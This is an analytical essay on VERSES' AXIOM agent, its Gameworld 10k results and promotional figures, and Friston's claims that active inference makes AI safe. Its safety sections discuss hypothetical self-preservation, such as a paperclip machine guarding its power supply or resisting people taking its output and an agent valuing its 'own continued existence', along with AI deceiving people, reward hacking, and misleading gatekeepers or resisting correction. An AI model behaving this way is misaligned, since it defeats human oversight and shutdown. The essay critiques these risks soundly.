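VERSES published its best evidence in May 2025. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025), which Friston co-authored, introduced a new agent and a new benchmark, Gameworld 10k.

In one of the games, Explode, the player moves a bucket to catch falling bombs. AXIOM first sorts the pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and size. It then groups similar-looking objects into types, so that what it learns about one bomb applies to the next. It also builds a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left, that all objects share. It learns to predict which motion comes next and whether the player will score a point, given the player's action, the type of object and what is nearby.

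AXIOM starts with a small model and adds a component when no existing one explains a new observation well. Every 500 frames it checks for components it can merge, so several that each record a point lost at the bottom of the screen can become one general rule. In some games the score depends heavily on merging. In Hunt, for example, the average score fell from 206 to 48 without it.

AXIOM chooses a move by simulating up to 512 action sequences and scoring them by expected free energy, which accounts for both likely rewards and what the model would learn. It uses no neural network, and it learns from each frame as it arrives instead of storing old frames for repeated training.

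Heins and colleagues compared it with two deep-learning agents. BBF learns directly which actions pay off, while Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. Neither is an LLM. Each agent played each game in ten separate runs of 10,000 steps, or roughly 12 minutes of play, gaining a point for a success and losing one for a failure. These are the average total scores:

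| Game | Task | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Fly between pipes | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | Play a version of Pong | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | Cross a busy road | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | Dodge other cars | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | Catch bombs | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | Catch fruit, avoid rocks | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | Collect coins, avoid dogs | 190 | −26 | −21 |
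| Hunt | Collect items, avoid obstacles | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | Break bricks with a ball | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | Jump over obstacles | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the best average in six games, by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt. It tied for best in Aviate and Jump and came last in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues wrote that it was better or on par in every game. Even with ten times as many steps, DreamerV3 stayed below AXIOM's level in both Gold and Hunt, while BBF reached it in Hunt but not in Gold.

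AXIOM chooses actions that help it learn, which Friston singled out in a VERSES newsletter as "a key advance that is missing from conventional approaches", but this feature did not produce its high scores. When Heins and colleagues switched off the reward for gaining information, the average score rose in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. With the reward on, AXIOM repeated collisions that lost it points. In Cross, the version without it gave up trying to cross the road after a few accidents and got the best score of all. That is partly a flaw in the test, since an agent that stops trying to cross should not win. The researchers expect seeking information to help more in games where rewards are hard to find, but the Gameworld results do not show that it does.

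### 60%, 97% and 39 times

VERSES (2025) announced that AXIOM was "up to 60% better, 97% more efficient and learns 39 times faster" than DreamerV3. These figures come from *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’*, a VERSES white paper for non-specialists, and none of them appears in the research paper.

The 60% figure compares overall scores of 0.77 and 0.48, on a scale where VERSES set random play at 0 and optimal play at 1. The other two figures both come from the same result. AXIOM needed 0.16 hours on a graphics chip to reach competent play, a score of about 0.5, while DreamerV3 needed 6.23 hours. DreamerV3 therefore took 39 times as long, which means AXIOM took 97% less time. BBF, the more efficient rival, took only 3.6 times as long as AXIOM.

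The factor of 39 arises because AXIOM needed 7.6 times fewer steps and each step took about a fifth of the time. The time per step is less certain. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses' AXIOM*, reported a rerun of the experiment for the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics, in which steps averaged 0.47 seconds for AXIOM and 1.03 for DreamerV3. With those timings the overall advantage would be about 16 times, although they warned that their figures for AXIOM may include some overhead. That would still be a big saving in chip time, but none of these tests measured electricity.

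The rerun confirmed the game scores. All the averages fell within one standard deviation of the originals, and DreamerV3 again won Cross and Drive, and this time also won Impact. But the rerun was not fully independent. VERSES submitted the code for review, and the report lists Agrawal as a VERSES research assistant, whereas the VERSES press release gives his affiliation as Soothsayer. The rerun also left out BBF. Ten days after the first announcement, VERSES (2025) claimed "99% less compute" and credited Soothsayer with the validation, but Deshpande and colleagues had reported only that AXIOM often took less than half as long per step.

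### From ten games to general intelligence

VERSES designed both AXIOM and the games used to test it, and the two are closely matched. The games consist of single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and affect one another only at close range. The VERSES white paper lists much the same facts among the assumptions built into AXIOM, while BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn them from scratch. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that people engineered these assumptions and AXIOM did not discover them. When the researchers also set by hand the distance at which objects interact, the score in Cross rose from −68 to −18.

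Building in knowledge about objects is a sensible way to save data, but it isn't unique to active inference. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes a deep-learning agent that also models objects to save data. Deep learning has also advanced since DreamerV3. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that scored 69.7% on a survival game after a million steps, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 after the same number of steps and 65% for humans. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from recorded play to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Heins and colleagues left both Atari and Minecraft to future work.

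AXIOM also learned each game separately, so its scores don't show how much it could carry over from one game to another. Training an LLM takes a lot of energy and data, but the same model can then be used for a huge range of tasks. To show that active inference could reach general intelligence with less of both, VERSES would have needed to build one system that handled a comparable range of tasks and measure all the energy and data it used.

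The computation AXIOM needs might grow quickly as scenes become more complex. Its updates take longer as its model gains components, and planning already takes at least 14 times as long as updating. In the rerun by Deshpande and colleagues, a step in Cross, which has many cars, took nearly three times as long as a step in Impact. A kitchen contains far more objects than either game, and few of them are a single colour.

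## Did Friston show that active inference would make AI safe?

An AI could run on 20 watts and still do harm, so safety needs an argument of its own. Friston made four claims that bear on it:

1. The free energy principle rules out runaway machines.
2. Many small agents that share beliefs and are curious about people are a better goal than one giant system.
3. People can inspect the models such agents use.
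4. Intelligence may be possible only within a middle range of sizes.

Friston made the first and last claims in interviews. The other two are in the VERSES white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), which both of the company's founders co-wrote.

### The paperclip machine

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a very capable AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Friston told Singularity's Steven Parton that this is "actually disallowed under the free energy principle". (The machine transcript has "paradox" where he must have said something about paperclips, but Parton's reply makes the meaning clear.) Friston argued that the principle is about sustainability, and that any system that will still be here in a century must have suitable constraints.

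Parton objected that although the human nervous system has built its model of the world over perhaps 600 million years, language and culture now let people remake their surroundings. He asked whether people could therefore build systems that break the natural constraints.

Friston agreed that there was a danger. He said that the principle describes a utopia but that "there's also a dystopia", and that evolution can break down when surroundings change too quickly. Still, he expected selection to eliminate bad machines, partly through the market. He said "no one's going to buy" a smart office that locked everyone in, supposedly for their own good.

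This works for a product that soon harms its buyer. But smokers bought cigarettes for decades, and drivers bought leaded petrol even though everyone else breathed the fumes. Selection also acts only after the harm is done. The smart office loses customers only after it has locked somebody in, and if an AI did something irreversible, buyers might never get the chance to reject it.

A more serious problem with the word "disallowed" is that a system must preserve itself to last, and that need not be good for anyone else. A paperclip machine that melted down its own motors would not last, but one that kept spare parts and guarded its power supply might. The white paper ties intelligent behaviour to an agent's "own continued existence", which is a worrying thing to build into a machine that people may need to switch off.

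On StarTalk, Friston said that engineers could use the theory to simulate natural intelligence in a robot, or even "in a terminator, should you want to", although strictly speaking a terminator would not comply with the principle. If engineers can still use the mathematics to build one, the fact that it doesn't comply would not make people any safer.

### One equation, two robots

Friston told StarTalk that the principle is "not a prescription for what is the best place to be".

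Suppose a household robot has one spool of steel wire. It can use the wire to mend a fence or to make paperclips, and either job will go as planned. In active inference, a designer writes preferences as probabilities, so that an outcome the agent strongly prefers is one it strongly expects to see. We can give one robot a 99% preference for a mended fence and 1% for paperclips, and give a second robot the reverse. Neither job teaches the robot anything, so expected free energy is just the negative logarithm of the preference, and the lowest score wins:

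| | Mend the fence | Make paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that prefers a mended fence | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Robot that prefers paperclips | 4.61 | 0.01 |

Both robots behave perfectly by the standards of the theory. They use the same equation and the same model of wire, and differ only in the two numbers that the designer typed in.

Curiosity also affects both robots in the same way. Suppose neither knows whether the owner is at home and each gives it a 50% chance. Finding out has a value of ln 2, or about 0.69, so if a trip to the living room has a penalty of 0.4, both robots will go and look. The first can then ask her how she wants the fence if she is home, and the second will know whether anyone is around to stop it.

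VERSES made a better argument than Friston's remark about paperclips. *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, the company's follow-up to the open letter to OpenAI, described objectives based on homeostasis as "intrinsically self-limiting". A thermostat stops heating at 20 degrees, whereas a system that maximises reward can always seek more. The argument has some merit, since a robot that prefers to see about 20 paperclips has no reason to make a thousand.

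But somebody has to choose the target of 20 paperclips, and could just as easily choose a billion. Even a robot that wants exactly 20 has a reason to stop people from taking one. Active inference can also describe maximisers. Friston and colleagues treat a form of reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and hardly cares about anything else.

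VERSES added that an agent's idea of homeostasis could evolve along with its model. This might avoid reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, but it might also let the agent's preferences drift away from its designers'.

### Many small agents

The white paper argues that general intelligence and superintelligence will emerge from a network of people and machines, which it calls "shared intelligence". The agents in this network would exchange beliefs, along with how confident they are in them.

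Friston and colleagues explain the idea with an elephant in a dark room. One person could feel a tail, then legs, then a trunk, and slowly work out what was there. Six people could work it out much faster by telling each other what they felt, provided they all know what a trunk is. Artificial agents would likewise need a shared model and a common language. VERSES was helping to develop one as an open technical standard, which it said would help humanity avoid "dystopian outcomes".

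Sharing beliefs makes a group more reliable only if its members have separate evidence. Suppose the odds that an unseen object is an elephant start at 1 to 1, and each touch triples them. Six people who each touch a different part bring the odds to 3⁶, or 729 to 1. If one person touches a leg and the other five only repeat that person's report, the odds should be 3 to 1. A network that counts the repeats as new evidence will still reach 729 to 1. The white paper warns more generally against losing "a healthy diversity of perspectives" and notes that agents with preferences about whom they talk to can form echo chambers.

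The white paper also calls for AI that is curious about people. It says a truly intelligent generative AI would "want to know what we are likely to select" from the things it offers. An AI could use that knowledge to deceive people as well as to help them.

Friston's main worry about networks was too much connection. He told Singularity that he could imagine other routes to dystopia, but this was the only one he could see actually happening. In Hbar Journal's *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*, he said, "Dense connectivity is the killer. It is death." In his theory, a thing exists only as long as it has a boundary, called a Markov blanket, through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. These boundaries depend on sparse connections, because if everything affects everything else directly, no separate things are left. Friston feared that globalisation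 and the new ability to communicate with anybody were wearing these boundaries away.

This is odd coming from the chief scientist of a company that wanted to connect people, places and machines in one web. Friston would presumably answer that the web should be sparse. In the white paper, each agent attends only to the messages it expects to be most informative. That limits how much an agent takes in, but an agent can choose its messages well and still belong to a network that is too dense. The white paper also gives no figure for how dense is too dense, which a designer would need to avoid the danger.

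A network of small agents can also contain hostile ones. Friston and colleagues mention the risk that it could come to resemble predators and prey in nature, and the need to counterbalance abuses of power. Wolves and deer have coexisted for a very long time, so an arrangement can last without being good for all its members.

Much of this was a plan. The white paper's roadmap allowed two years for "sympathetic" AI, which can take its users' perspective, and eight years for shared intelligence. It described even a proof of principle for shared intelligence as "aspirational". VERSES ended its research after three and a half years.

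### Inspecting the model

The claim about inspection is the most useful of the four for engineers. In an active inference agent, preferences and beliefs can have their own labelled places in the model. Anyone who inspected the paperclip robot's model would find the 99% straight away and could change it before switching the robot on. Friston and colleagues call such models "explicitly queryable" and say that investigators could examine their inferences forensically, for instance to find and measure bias.

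It is less clear how far this extends to capable systems. VERSES wrote that it could build large models out of small ones and "always interpret" what each contributes, because each part is well understood. But people can understand individual drivers fairly well and still be surprised by traffic jams. The white paper says that higher intelligence will emerge from interactions between agents and leaves open whether a new collective mind would emerge. If one did, its designers could not learn everything that matters about it by studying its parts.

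A model that learns its own structure is also harder to interpret than one whose structure was written by a person. AXIOM's components are easy to interpret partly because its designers decided in advance that the world consists of simple objects. An agent that had to find its own categories for human affairs might form thousands that people have no names for.

The white paper also acknowledges that biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology. It says "narrowly technical means" cannot solve this problem and calls for some combination of social policy, regulation and ethical norms.

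### A middle size for intelligence

On Machine Learning Street Talk in September 2025, Friston suggested there might be a "Goldilocks zone" for intelligence. According to the show notes, intelligence doesn't seem to exist in atoms or at the scale of planets and solar systems, but thrives at scales in between. The claim in the episode's title, that intelligence "can't" get too large, is firmer than Friston's suggestion.

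Friston's theory gives a reason for the lower limit. Random jolts dominate the motion of very small things. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), which Friston co-wrote, explains that the jolts average out in large things, which therefore respond to outside influences in a regular way. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) links the self-organisation of living things to this regular behaviour. But the jolts average out even more in a planet than in a person, so this argument sets no upper limit.

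Speed might limit how large a planning system can be. Friston told Hbar Journal that larger boundaries tend to change more slowly, with the biosphere among the slowest. A system that took centuries to respond would be a poor planner. But a data centre is far smaller than a planet and reacts in a fraction of a second, so even if Friston is right about planets, this limit would not rule out a dangerous AI.

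The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the white paper, which expected its network to lead to a "planetary-scale, distributed super-intelligence". Friston would have to explain what allows a network of that size, but not a planet, to be intelligent.

### What does the principle exclude?

The problem with the word "disallowed" is part of a more general objection to the free energy principle. If the principle fits everything that persists, it's hard to see what it excludes. The StarTalk host who asked whether Friston was only putting fancier words on known facts called this "an after the fact pastiche". The white paper is open to the same objection because it says its approach applies at any scale, "from rocks to rockstars".

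In a long comment under The Brains Blog's *AI and Agency*, a video interview with Friston, Wolfgang Stegemann argued that people can redescribe any observation as free energy minimisation, and that it is circular to explain survival by a principle that is itself defined by survival. He also complained that the theory assumes goals and preferences without explaining where they come from.

Friston gave Hbar Journal much the same reply he gave StarTalk, that the principle is a method, a tool that "has to be applied". In the Brains Blog interview, as Stegemann reports it, he distinguished the principle, which nobody can falsify, from models of particular processes, which people can test. Stegemann called this a deflection, but physicists treat the principle of least action, Friston's usual comparison, the same way. They use it to write down equations for a pendulum or a planet, and they test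 those equations rather than the principle by itself.

This is a reasonable defence of the science, but it defeats the argument about paperclips. If the free energy principle is a tool of the same kind, it can describe a paperclip machine as well as a nurse, and cannot rule out either. If it does rule something out, Friston needs to say which lasting systems it excludes and why, and critics could then look for such a system.

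Stegemann's complaint about goals leads to a problem David Hume observed in the eighteenth century, that writers on morals move from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be without explaining the step. The hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk discussed this problem with Friston in March 2023. The episode has a 27-minute chapter on "is" and "ought", followed by shorter ones on whether people can be evil and on ethics in AI.

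The free energy principle describes how lasting things behave. To conclude from it that an AI ought to treat people well requires a further premise about what is good, such as "people's lives matter". Friston tended to supply this premise through the word "sustainability", which describes how long something lasts but also sounds like praise. A dictatorship that lasted a thousand years would be sustainable in the first sense, but that wouldn't make it good.

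### Writing the preferences

Researchers who work on aligning active inference agents, including Friston, do not assume that the mathematics will supply good values. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent's behaviour depends only on its generative model, which contains its preferences. Aligning an agent therefore means choosing the right model, which the paper calls "an open problem". Friston is a co-author, and the lead author worked at VERSES.

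They propose that an agent should learn how other agents see the world, infer from this what they want, and help them get it. As an example, they sketch a mathematical version of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot acts cautiously to keep others from being badly off. Some of this caution comes from expected free energy, which can also be written as the sum of risk (how far the agent's predictions are from its preferences) and ambiguity (how little its observations will tell it about the state of the world). An agent that minimises it therefore tends to avoid situations it could not read clearly. An agent that wanted only to make paperclips would be cautious in the same way, but to protect its paperclip production rather than people.

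Understanding other people's wishes does not by itself make an AI act on them, so designers have to build in this last step of the proposal. They also have to decide whose wishes count when people disagree, and whether someone who buys cigarettes wants to smoke or quit. Da Costa and colleagues describe their roadmap as "high-level and conceptual" and leave numerical studies for later.

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) does include a simulation, in which a self-driving car must choose between two legal duties, staying behind a solid line and making way for an emergency vehicle. The car's preferences depend on the legal context. It normally prefers to see itself in its own lane, but when it has to give way, it prefers to have crossed the line. It can therefore follow both a rule and an exception to it, which a single fixed ranking of outcomes would not allow.

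This is a sensible design, and it confirms that the values come from outside the agent. Constant and colleagues distinguish what an agent "should" do because of its algorithm, which is to minimise free energy, from what it should do under social or legal norms. Their car obeys traffic law because they wrote the law into its preferences. If they had reversed those preferences, the same program would block ambulances. Their aim is also modest, since they hope for agents that act "lawfully like we do, more often than not".

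*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) instead uses free energy to measure risk for gatekeepers that monitor multi-agent systems. A gatekeeper could catch a dangerous action that the agent's designers had missed, though someone still has to specify which outcomes are bad. All of these methods would face a harder test with an agent capable enough to mislead its gatekeeper or resist correction, which a simulated car that only decides when to change lanes cannot do.
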